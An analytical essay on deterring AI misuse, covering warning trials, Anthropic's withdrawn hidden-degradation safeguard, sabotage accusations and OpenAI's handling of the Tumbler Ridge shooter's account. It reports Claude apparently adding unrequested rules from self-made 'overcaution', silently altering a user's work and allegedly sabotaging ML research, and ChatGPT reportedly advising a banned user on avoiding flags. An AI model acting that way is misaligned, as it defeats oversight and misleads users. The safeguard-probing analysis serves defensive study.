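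A later trial used a shorter banner that said only that the system was under continuous surveillance and recorded everything. START's *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers’ Active Engagement* (2015) reports that, across 660 computers, those with the banner averaged almost the same number of intrusions (4.48) as those without it (4.44). Among intruders who had typed no commands on their first visit, 38% of those who saw the banner typed some on the second, compared with 47% of those who didn't. The banner made no such difference among intruders who had already typed commands, 67% of whom did so again with it and 63% without. It may have deterred hesitant intruders but not those who had already started typing commands.

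This trial came close to a direct test of visible and invisible safeguards. Each computer had only the banner, only surveillance software, both or neither. But the researchers merged the four groups into two for the analysis, with and without the banner, so the results don't show whether the software made any difference without the banner.

CrimeSolutions reviewed these studies along with a third, in which a banner had no significant effect on whether intruders explored the computer or changed its file permissions. It rates the approach "Ineffective", despite the shorter intrusions.

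The results probably differ from those of the pornography trials because GetFit's visitors saw the warning before doing anything illegal, while the intruders had already broken in and could not undo the offence by leaving. Intruders also often use automated tools, and a banner has no effect on a script. Warnings also have no effect on someone who sends thousands of requests to an AI model through a program and never reads the replies that contain them.

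The intruder studies are probably the better guide to committed cyber misuse of AI, though even they may overstate how easily the most capable groups are deterred. According to START, Maimon expected the findings to apply to most computers but not to government and financial networks, which attract more sophisticated hackers.

Someone who is misusing an AI service and fears monitoring might ask fewer questions, leave out the most incriminating details or spread the work over several accounts. These forms of restrictive deterrence could slow the project, but they would also give the provider less to detect. A fall in flags after a provider announces new monitoring could therefore mean that people are misusing the service less or that they are hiding it better.

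### OpenAI's warnings and one-day suspensions

OpenAI's November 2026 measures against people who look for child sexual abuse material through ChatGPT include a warning, a 24-hour suspension and heavier penalties for repeat attempts, up to a police report. According to Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una herramienta para detectar material de abuso infantil* (2026), the warning explains the consequences of sexualising children even when the material requested is AI-generated. Some users might otherwise think that an image with no real child in it is harmless or legal.

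This design fits the research on punishment well. The first penalty is mild but immediate, so the user learns that OpenAI noticed and sees it as more likely to notice next time. The threat of a police report is severe but more distant. The offer of support also gives the person something else to do, as the therapeutic messages on GetFit did. The suspension prevents further attempts from that account for a day, so a fall in its requests during those 24 hours isn't evidence of deterrence.

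According to Newsroom America, OpenAI received advice from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity behind Stop It Now, and from researchers including Joel Scanlan, who worked on the GetFit and Pornhub studies. Newsroom America also mentions an independent evaluation of a trial of deterrent messages, but neither its account nor Europa Press's coverage includes results from ChatGPT. The warnings were less than three weeks old at the start of December, so there has been little time to learn whether people who receive them stop.

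When data arrive, a low rate of repeat violations won't by itself show that the message worked as intended. A person may have sought help, become more careful about wording, or gone to a different chatbot. OpenAI could learn more by randomly varying the message, as the GetFit researchers did, and comparing what happens over the following months, including how often the same people return on new accounts. It could not see what they do on other companies' services. OpenAI's guidance for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, recommends similar warnings in apps built on its models, which would at least leave fewer places where the person sees no warning.

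### What AI users do after a warning or a ban

There is very little direct evidence on whether warnings or bans deter people from misusing AI. Companies' counts of banned accounts don't show how many people stopped, so the remaining evidence is the individual cases companies choose to publish.

Those cases mostly show displacement rather than deterrence. The covert research platform and the Alibaba campaign both continued through other accounts after Anthropic's bans. The Zhipu employees gave up on Fable, but they also count as displaced because they moved to other models.

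This record understates how often deterrence works, perhaps badly. Someone who returns after a ban may leave traces that an investigator can find, but someone who reads a warning and abandons a scam leaves none. People who never tried because they had heard about monitoring don't appear in any company's records. The published cases therefore show that bans fail to stop some determined groups, but not how often bans or warnings work.

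*Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) separates specific deterrence, which acts on the person a platform has warned or punished, from general deterrence, which acts on others who might do the same. An AI provider could study specific deterrence by following accounts after a warning. General deterrence is harder to measure. It also depends on publicity, because a private email about a suspension reaches only one person. Anthropic's threat reports may deter other misusers by showing that investigators do link accounts, though they also show that some groups accomplished a good deal before they were caught.

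### Who gives up, and who goes elsewhere

Curious users don't plan to use the answer, so *G* is small for them and stopping them prevents little harm. A refusal or a mild warning should stop most of them, but not those whose goal is to beat the safeguard.

Deterrence probably does the most good with opportunistic users. Someone considering a scam because a model makes it easy may drop the idea if it would take an evening's work and they might lose an account they also use for their job. Opportunistic users are also the misusers most like GetFit's visitors, so the experimental evidence is strongest for them.

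Determined novices value their goal far more than an account, so fear of a ban may barely deter them. A credible risk that the provider will go to the police could matter more, but only to someone who expects to be alive and free afterwards. Repeated effort may deter them more than threats do, since a novice who needs help with many steps has to make the effort *E* many times.

Organised groups can treat bans as a running cost. If a group expects 30 bans and pays $50 for a new identity after each one, the bans cost it $1,500, which won't discourage a fraud that brings in millions. Police in the provider's country may also be unable to reach state-backed groups. Judging by the intruders Maimon studied, such groups may become quicker and more careful under monitoring but will probably keep going.

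An open-weight model changes the calculation for all four kinds of misuser because it raises *A*. Someone running one at home has no account to lose and no provider watching, so the perceived risk and the penalty from a provider drop to zero. The remaining drawbacks are the effort of setting it up and any difference in ability. Suppose a hosted model's help is worth 100 to someone, and an open-weight model's is worth 70 after the trouble of installing it. If safeguards reduce the hosted model's value to that person by just over 30, they will switch to the open-weight model and still get most of the help they wanted. Raising the hosted provider's penalty further has no effect on them after they switch.

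Displacement can still reduce harm if the alternative model is less useful for misuse. Suppose 100 people would each have a 10% chance of succeeding with a hosted model, so that about ten would succeed. Because of its safeguards, 40 give up and the other 60 switch to an open-weight model. If their chance of success there is 4%, the expected number of successes falls to 2.4. If the open-weight model is just as useful to them, the number falls only to six, and no provider can see those six.

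## Hidden limits on answers: the argument and the Claude Fable 5 case

A provider has two ways to avoid showing misusers which of their attempts failed. It can use hidden observation, such as silent flagging, which records what the user does without changing the answer. Or it can use hidden intervention, which changes the answer and includes hidden degradation.

Hidden observation and hidden degradation affect honest users very differently when the provider makes a mistake. If a classifier mistakes a security engineer's mail-server request for an attack, the engineer loses some privacy under hidden observation but still gets the real answer. With hidden degradation, the model might report that it found no flaws, and the engineer might leave the server exposed.

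### Two days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the launch announcement, it said classifiers would hand requests in three areas to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and promised to tell users each time. The areas were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a critical post from the next day, points out that the announcement left out a fourth area, which appeared only in the system card.

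Fable 5's hidden limits applied to requests about "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. The card's examples were systems for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and for spreading training over many computers, and the design of machine learning chips. When Fable 5 detected such a request, it would still answer, but less effectively and without notifying the user.

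The passage Willison quotes from the card lists three methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model reads. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of parameters, which a provider can keep separate from the main model and switch on for selected requests. Anthropic estimated that these interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

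*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers, developers and policy experts began objecting within hours. On 10 June Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The next day, Anthropic revised the system card to describe the same announced fallbacks and API blocks it uses in the other three areas.

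### The probing argument

Anthropic explained its original choice in a statement to developers, quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. People can probe a visible safeguard by trying variations until one gets through, so it has to be robust before launch, and that takes time.
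2. A hidden safeguard denies them this feedback.
3. Anthropic can therefore aim a hidden safeguard at a narrower set of requests and release it sooner, with very few false positives.
4. Hiding the safeguard therefore costs honest users little.

A misuser who can see each block can find the edge of the blocked area and work just outside it, so a provider has to block a wide margin of harmless requests around the harmful ones. If the blocks are hidden and nobody can find the edge, the provider can block fewer harmless requests.

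There is good evidence that people probe visible safeguards. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* cites an automated attack by the UK AI Security Institute that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers by using the classifiers' decisions as feedback. Attackers also used this kind of feedback in Anthropic's live-blocking test of self-assessment.

Hiding the safeguard may have another advantage, which Anthropic's statement doesn't mention. A competitor who sees a fallback notice has reason to take the request to another company's model immediately, while one who doesn't know the answers are deliberately worse may stay and waste weeks on them.

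### Can a capable user notice the weaker answers?

A user can recognize a visible block after one request, but has to compare many answers to notice hidden degradation, because even an unrestricted model sometimes fails.

The table assumes that Fable 5 at full strength completes 80% of some kind of programming task. It shows roughly how many tasks a user would need to run in each condition, at full strength and with the suspected restriction, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. It allows the usual 5% chance of a false alarm.

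| Success rate when weakened | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 75% | About 1,100 |
| 60% | About 80 |
| 30% | About 15 |

If the safeguard withholds only a little help, therefore, few users will notice, but a competitor still gets most of what they wanted. Anyone who keeps good records can detect the safeguard when it withholds a lot.

Hiding the safeguard makes systematic probing more expensive. Interconnects gives a launch price of $50 per million output tokens, so a task that produces 20,000 tokens costs about $1. Someone testing 100 variations against a visible block would spend at most about $100. If the safeguard is hidden and each variation needs 80 tasks to show whether the answers have got worse, the total rises to about $8,000. This might stop a student, but the main targets were companies training frontier models, which could easily pay it.

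The comparison also requires a sample of full-strength answers. Readers of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* disagreed about how hard that would be to get. One expected Chinese developers to work out the pattern within hours and then treat a weakened answer like a refusal. Another doubted that people who had never seen the unrestricted model do AI research could easily recognise the restricted version. Neither had tested their claim, and Anthropic withdrew the safeguard before anyone could learn much from it.

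The first reader also compared the policy to shadow banning, in which a social media platform makes someone's posts harder to find without telling them. This reader thought both mostly affect ordinary people who lack the means to detect them. That fits the cost estimate above, although a small company trying to build a competing model might also lack the means.

The same post also raises, in a footnote, the question of why Anthropic didn't hide its safeguards for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more urgent. Hiding them might make them harder to evade, because an attacker would struggle to tell whether Fable 5 had missed a flaw or concealed it. But the mail-server engineer would have the same problem, and a false assurance that software is safe could do more damage than an open refusal. That seems a good reason to keep the cybersecurity safeguards visible.

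### Secrecy and weak classifiers

Critics called the policy "security by obscurity", meaning protection that depends on an opponent not knowing how a system works. Cryptographers have distrusted this since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained the whole system except the key. Designs leak, and replacing one is much harder than changing a key.

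The principle doesn't apply neatly to classifiers. A classifier has no key or other small secret that a provider can protect while publishing the rest. It's also much weaker than a good cipher, because it will misclassify some harmful requests as harmless, and anyone who can test it freely will eventually find them. Banks and email providers keep their fraud and spam rules secret for similar reasons.

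Anthropic also published more than the phrase "security by obscurity" suggests. It disclosed that the safeguard existed, what it covered and roughly how it worked, and hid only whether it had acted on a particular request. Many login pages similarly report that "the username or password is wrong" without specifying which. But honest users can at least see that a login has failed, whereas they couldn't tell whether this safeguard had acted on their request.

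Secrecy can slow the loss of recall as people learn to evade a classifier, but it doesn't raise the classifier's initial recall. If a classifier recognises 60 of 100 requests for help with frontier development, the other 40 get full-strength answers whether the safeguard is visible or hidden. Secrecy is most useful for delaying evasion while the provider builds something better, and Anthropic's statement suggests that this was its purpose.

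A provider can also make probing harder without hiding its blocks, as Anthropic does by charging for some blocked requests in this category, or it can look for accounts that send long runs of similar blocked requests. Neither measure requires the provider to weaken answers secretly, though both still let a misuser see clearly that a request was blocked.

### What the 0.03% figure leaves out

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. That figure covers every request the safeguard would act on, rightly or wrongly, so it is not a false-positive rate. In 10 million requests, the safeguard would act on about 3,000. All 3,000 could be attempts to build a competing frontier model, or most could come from students and academics.

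The figure is also an average that includes people who never do this kind of work. If 0.5% of requests involved building or training AI models, the same 3,000 requests would be 6% of them. Anthropic said the limits would affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but most organisations don't train models, so this could still include many of those that do.

Outsiders had no good way to check the hidden safeguard for mistakes. They would have to infer from the quality of an answer whether the safeguard had affected it, and only Anthropic could confirm this from its records. When a fallback is visible, users can count the notices they get, compare them with other users' and publish examples of mistakes.

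Some evidence supports the claim that secrecy allowed a narrower safeguard. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, the company warned that there would be more false positives, as its argument predicts. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking questionable mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that the reader wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told.

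But the visible version seems to have improved fairly quickly. By September, Anthropic listed frontier development among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. It gave no figures, and the rates could still be high for machine-learning engineers. Even so, this suggests that Anthropic needed secrecy mainly to launch in June, and could make a visible safeguard reasonably precise within about three months. *Refusals and fallback*, an Anthropic guide for developers, still warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger a block.

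Changing the model's behaviour also introduces errors. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what it calls apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not increase apparent distress, and Anthropic expected it to have little effect beyond the targeted work. But the prototypes' problems show that a provider has to test the intervention as well as the classifier that triggers it.

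### The cost to someone wrongly affected

A user who doesn't know that a safeguard has acted can't appeal or rephrase, and has no reason to switch models. The developer Jonathon Ready, whose post Willison had linked to, gave an example from work on a small travel app. Ready had trained the app's search-ranking models using techniques that only AI labs used a few years earlier. If Claude gave bad advice on this work, Ready couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had taken effect.

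The doubt also affects people whose requests never trigger the safeguard. As an invented example, suppose Fable 5 gives bad answers to 10% of machine-learning questions at full strength and 50% when weakened. If the safeguard acts on 1% of a user's questions, about 5% of the bad answers that user sees will be weakened responses. For someone who works closer to the restricted area and triggers it on 20% of questions, the share is about 56%. Neither user can tell which bad answers were weakened, or even whether the safeguard acts on 1% or 20% of their questions.

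Some researchers changed their plans because of this. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the author's friends in AI safety research could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and that they were very hesitant to use Fable 5. Research on making models safer during training is especially close to ordinary frontier development. The policy hindered these researchers as soon as they read it, so the share of traffic affected was a poor measure of the harm to them.

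The provider also loses user reports of false positives, because users don't know when one has occurred. The same post raises the concern that a hidden safeguard could gradually expand, with users noticing only that the model seemed worse.

The claim that hiding the safeguard does little harm to honest users is therefore the weakest part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic's estimate may have been accurate, and the safeguard may have been narrower than a visible one. But a small number of false positives can still do a lot of harm if users can't detect them and many more people have to wonder whether they are affected.

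### Objections to the secrecy and objections to the restriction

Critics had two objections, and fixing one did not fix the other. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, accepted the announced filters and complained mainly about deception. In his post, he called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying the user "categorically misaligned" and asked why Anthropic didn't simply use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests. Anthropic did so soon afterwards. Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

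Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself, so making the fallback visible does not answer his objection. In the post Goldman quotes, he argued that Anthropic would continue to use its best model for frontier research while holding others back, so the frontier would still advance and more of the power would end up with one company.

Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, worried that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety concerns are hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. The secrecy made this suspicion much easier to believe, but the restriction would have raised it anyway, because it blocked work that Anthropic's competitors also do.

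Anthropic had noncommercial reasons for the restriction. In the system card, it says it is concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers' work on powerful systems without comparable safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibit using Claude to build competing models, but they mainly restrain people who intend to follow them. But Howard's objection remains strong, because slowing competitors reduces the overall pace of development only if Anthropic doesn't use the advantage to speed up.

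*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary on the release, calls the restriction legitimate even if Anthropic's motives were partly competitive, but the secrecy a serious mistake, which the company fixed within 48 hours. Willison welcomed the visible version but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. People with either view could reject hidden degradation, which helps explain why opposition to it was so broad.

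In Anthropic's defence, it disclosed the policy before anyone discovered it, but the disclosure was poor. In the launch announcement, Anthropic told readers they would be informed about fallbacks and listed the areas the classifiers covered, so someone who read only that page would have had no reason to expect a hidden safeguard in a fourth area.

### A limit set in training, and new accusations

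Anthropic has since restricted AI research in a different way. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), a German news report, summarises Anthropic's November announcement of Fable 5.2. During training, Anthropic limited the model's progress in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. Fable 5.2 is about as capable as the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 in areas such as writing highly optimised code for AI chips and improving language-model architectures. Anthropic says the limits do not affect conventional machine-learning research, programming with agents or interpretability research (the study of how models work internally).

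A limit set in training applies to everyone, so users can't get around it by disguising a request, and the provider doesn't need a classifier to identify them. It is very different from hidden degradation because the model still gives the best answer it can, even though no notice appears when a user reaches the limit. But the provider can't easily lift it for trusted users, and Mythos 5.2, the version for vetted organisations, has the same limit. KIberblick notes that the boundary is unclear, so some users may run into it during work they consider ordinary.

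Accusations of sabotage returned on 24 November. According to Pearl (2026) in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, Pietro Schirano, a developer and former Anthropic contractor, wrote that Claude tried to sabotage machine-learning research at every stage. He had built a tool to send such work to other companies' models. Another developer, Astropulse, compared a model after 24,000 training steps under Claude's supervision with one after only 4,000 steps under Google's Gemini Neon, and reported that an audit by Gemini had found deliberate choices to slow down other projects.

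Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", meaning while the model is responding to users, and hasn't trained Claude to sabotage work. Arbus suspected that many of the reports described "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task. Overcaution also happens with Opus 5.5, which doesn't have Fable 5.2's training limit. Some of the circulating screenshots came from the original Fable 5 system card, which Anthropic had replaced in June.

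The two explanations can look similar to a user. In one case, Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating platform Keeper AI, complained that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences. As Pearl describes the log Kozloski posted, Claude appeared to agree to a policy, later removed it and didn't report the change. If the log is accurate, Claude altered its work for Kozloski without telling him, whether or not anyone at Anthropic intended it.

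The evidence for deliberate sabotage is weak. KIberblick points out that the reports are individual observations, that some rely on a competitor's model as the judge, and that no one has independently investigated them. Other developers said OpenAI's coding agent makes similarly clumsy choices on unfamiliar problems. Astropulse's comparison doesn't show what caused the difference, since two agents can train a model differently for many reasons.

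The June episode probably made these accusations more believable. Users could point to a documented case in which Anthropic had planned to weaken answers about AI research, and some were still circulating that document five months later. Users might have suspected sabotage anyway, especially after Anthropic announced the training limit, so we can't tell from their reaction how much of the distrust came from the original policy.

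Anthropic now says its safeguards either block a request visibly or announce a fallback. OpenAI's stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts are also visible, though the rating behind them may not be. Unlike the June system card, neither policy reserves a right to weaken answers secretly. Users can't easily verify this from the answers alone, for the same reason they couldn't check the 0.03% figure. Arbus asked people who suspect a problem to send Anthropic their session identifier. The company can then investigate that case, but users still have to rely on its account of what happened.

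## When a safeguard becomes security theater

A company's account of its safeguards can reassure users who have to rely on it, even if the safeguards do very little. Security theater is a measure that makes people feel safer while doing little or nothing to protect them. In *Security Theater*, Popik traces the term to security expert Bruce Schneier's 2003 book *Beyond Fear*, which describes countermeasures that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality".

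*Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) argues that the best defences against terrorism, such as investigation and intelligence, are largely invisible. Silent monitoring for AI misuse can still be theater, just as visible refusals can. The public can't see when monitoring fails, and a company can reassure people by announcing it, whether or not anyone acts on the flags.

Schneier has also argued that reassurance has some value. In a conference talk covered by Linux Magazine's *USENIX LISA*, he said that perceived security should be part of every security measure. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* gives the example of airport checkpoints before September 2001. Hijackings were rare before the checkpoints and stayed rare afterwards, but many people wouldn't have flown without the checkpoints.

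Reassurance helps when people are more afraid than they need to be, but it does harm when it leads people to drop precautions they still need. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, describes a possible case. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert arrived. Some of the other protections worked, but a parent who is counting on an alert may check on a child less often, which is why the institute warns of "false confidence."

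### The removal test

A safeguard is theater if the company could remove it without misuse succeeding more often, sooner, or with less money or effort.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with a scam, and 600 of them succeed despite a safeguard, taking 20 minutes on average. If 620 would succeed without the safeguard, taking five minutes on average, it is weak but useful. If 600 would succeed in 20 minutes either way, the safeguard does nothing, and it is theater if people feel safer because of it.

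Whether a safeguard is security theater depends on who is attempting the misuse. A metal detector might stop a less prepared attacker, but Schneier pointed out in a post about a 2012 cinema shooting, collected in *Entries Tagged "security theater"*, that one wouldn't have stopped that gunman, who walked in unarmed and came back with his guns through a door he had propped open.

Testing a safeguard by removing it can also mislead when safeguards overlap. If two classifiers catch the same requests, removing either one changes nothing, so each looks like security theater even though removing both might let hundreds of harmful answers through. A company therefore has to test them together as well as separately.

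Three other kinds of safeguard can look like theater from outside:

| Kind of safeguard | What happens if the company removes it |
|---|---|
| Theater | Misuse stays about the same, and people feel less safe |
| Weak but useful | Misuse becomes slightly easier |
| Useful in general, but failed in one case | That case turns out the same, but others get worse |
| Kept for legal cover | The company is easier to sue, and misuse may or may not change |

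A company's motive doesn't determine whether its safeguard is security theater, because a safeguard that a lawyer insisted on may still work well, and one that a sincere safety team built may do nothing.

### Refusals and disclaimers that may change little

Refusing to give information that any search engine would supply seems to fail the test, since removing the refusal would save a misuser a minute or two. OpenAI announced a similar rule in October 2026. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, even when the detail is available elsewhere online. It won't reconstruct an attack, including which weapons the attacker used and how they got them.

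This rule has a reasonable defence. A search returns scattered pages, while a chatbot can combine them into one account, answer follow-up questions and adapt the result to the person's situation, so a refusal withholds more than the facts. A short delay may also deter someone acting on impulse, as the extra screen may have done for some visitors in the Australian warning trials. A refusal may also set a norm by showing a teenager that planning a massacre isn't an ordinary subject for conversation. That is plausible, though nobody seems to have tested it on chatbot users. But the limits apply whatever the user's reason for asking, so a student writing about gun policy also loses the detail.

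A disclaimer attached to a full answer is harder to defend. If a model gives complete instructions for defeating a lock and adds that the reader should only use them legally, a burglar can still follow the instructions. The best argument for the disclaimer is that it informs honest readers, who may not know that something is dangerous or illegal where they live. It can prevent accidents and unwitting offences, but probably very little deliberate misuse.

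Some models refuse a request in one wording and answer a paraphrase of it. If half of all paraphrases get through, a person who keeps trying will need two on average, so the refusal barely slows them down. It stops only people who don't try again. Many Pornhub sessions had only one warning, which suggests there may be quite a few such people.

Even weak refusals help a provider find misusers if someone there reviews accounts with long runs of refused requests. On a service that keeps no records, the same refusals would be much closer to theater.

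### Monitoring that leads nowhere

Flags that nobody reads are the most obvious failure of the removal test. If a classifier flags 10,000 conversations a day and reviewers get through 500, the other 9,500 flags protect nobody that day. A company could defend this by showing that reviewers take the most urgent cases first. Unread flags can also become useful later, but only if the company has kept the messages. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wanted OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year.

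Providers can also delete logs before anyone reviews them. If a provider deletes conversations after 30 days and its reviewers are 45 days behind, the reviewers will have nothing to read. Deletion protects honest users' privacy, and automated checks may already have run. But the provider shouldn't count those logs as a safeguard unless it reviews them in time or keeps the flagged ones for longer, as Anthropic does.

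Monitoring may also omit some products, as when Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers weren't running on its contractors' chats. Someone who knows about such a gap and wants to misuse a model can avoid monitoring just by switching products. A company with limited resources might sensibly start with its riskiest products, and contractors may pose less risk because the company knows who they are. But it still shouldn't let customers or regulators believe that the monitoring covers everything.

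A ban can fail to keep a person out if the company doesn't recognise them when they return, although they still lose the account's history and any paid features. OpenAI banned one person's account in June 2025 and didn't recognise them when they came back.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She shot her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and then killed herself. The B.C. government (2026) reports that 27 people were wounded.

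OpenAI's automated system detected the Canadian school shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. According to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), OpenAI said it had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities". The system sent the account to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police.

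About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Some safety staff wanted to. OpenAI's standard at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary later told Solomon that the company had not identified planning credible and imminent enough to meet it. OpenAI banned the account and didn't contact the police.

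OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about who made that decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints that people present at the shooting filed in September. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved, and denied that public relations played any part.

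Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it didn't know about until after the attack. Mark Follman, a journalist at *Mother Jones*, has since reviewed large parts of her history on both accounts. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT what had happened to her first account, and that it explained why the content had been flagged and reportedly advised her on avoiding another flag. ChatGPT refused some of her later requests but complied when she reworded them. She was still asking it about school shootings on the day of the attack.

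Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). The timing has drawn criticism. According to Seek Your Sounds, the provincial government says that OpenAI met its officials the day after the attack, at a previously arranged meeting, and did not mention any concerns about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. The next day, the company asked for an RCMP contact.

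In a letter to Solomon on 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police if the company discovered it under its current, more flexible criteria. Global News asked exactly when those criteria had changed but got no answer. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds.

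Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that OpenAI decided in July to notify parents with linked accounts when a teenager breaks its rules on violence. Under the October changes, ChatGPT can end a conversation in which someone seems fixated on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

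A federal judge in California ordered on 3 December that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs be released on 8 December, except for those about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had fought to keep the logs sealed. It is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about its policies and the shooter's use of ChatGPT, as The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported in October.

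### Theater, or a failed threshold decision?

The automated detection in June 2025 was a real safeguard. It picked out a future killer from among hundreds of millions of users, and without it OpenAI's reviewers might never have read the conversations. The referral process was real too, because the employees who debated the case had the option of calling the police. The failure seems to have been in the threshold decision, since OpenAI judged that the account fell below the threshold it had set and was badly wrong about the danger.

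The ban was much closer to theater in this case. It looked decisive, but Van Rootselaar continued on a new account. It may have made her harder to watch, since nothing connected the new account to the conversations that had worried the reviewers. Other people may give up after a ban, so her return doesn't show that bans are useless in general.

We don't know how to classify the monitoring of the second account, because OpenAI hasn't answered Follman's question about whether its systems ever flagged the account. If they didn't, the monitoring missed her, and if they did but nobody read the flag, the systems detected her and nobody responded. OpenAI's statement that it didn't know about the account doesn't rule out the second possibility, because an automated flag can sit unread in a queue. The chat logs may not settle the question either, since they would show the conversation but not necessarily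 what OpenAI's systems did with it.

It's also uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have had eight months, but they would have needed grounds to act and some way to help or restrain her. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in asking to move the lawsuits, argued that much of the evidence on causation is in British Columbia, as are the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials involved. OpenAI has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the effect of a referral would still have depended on what the people who received it could do.

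The main argument against a lower threshold is that it would send police to many people who pose no danger. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, fears it would also encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that the same duty would presumably spread to email, text messages and stored documents. OpenAI similarly explained its caution by saying that an unexpected police visit can be distressing.

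Deciding which banned accounts to refer to police is hard. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of them belong to people who will attack someone. If it refers every account, police get 1,000 referrals for each future attacker and may not have time to investigate any of them properly. If reviewers can narrow the list to 500 accounts that include eight of the ten, police get about 63 referrals for each attacker, but the company has not reported the other two, and people will scrutinize that decision after they attack.

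Geist argues that people should judge OpenAI by its process and whether the company followed it. That seems fair to the individual reviewers, but it works less well for the company, which chose the threshold and could follow it perfectly even if it were a bad one. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator whom Bond interviewed, objects that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them.

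Canada could set a national threshold instead of leaving the choice to companies, as David Eby, British Columbia's premier, has called for. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-policy clinic, points out that restricting access to chatbots wouldn't settle what a company must do after detecting alarming behaviour. It also describes reported talks between Solomon and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. The experts could catch some cases that a company would wrongly dismiss, without sending every flagged conversation to the police, but more people would read users' private conversations.

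### What more than 200 referrals can't show

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and said they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". But as Rijo points out, OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how many users or conversations they came from.

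Without that information, 200 could be far too many or far too few. If ChatGPT had 500 million users, OpenAI referred about one in every 2.5 million of them that quarter. OpenAI would publish the same number whether 150 of the 200 were planning violence and police stopped most of them, or 150 were writing fiction or venting after an argument and police already knew about the rest.

A change in the number of referrals would also be hard to interpret. If OpenAI reports 400 referrals in a later quarter, the increase could come from more violence, more users, better detection or a lower threshold. OpenAI has already loosened its criteria, so referrals should rise even if its detection hasn't improved. A company under public pressure could also raise the count by referring weaker cases.

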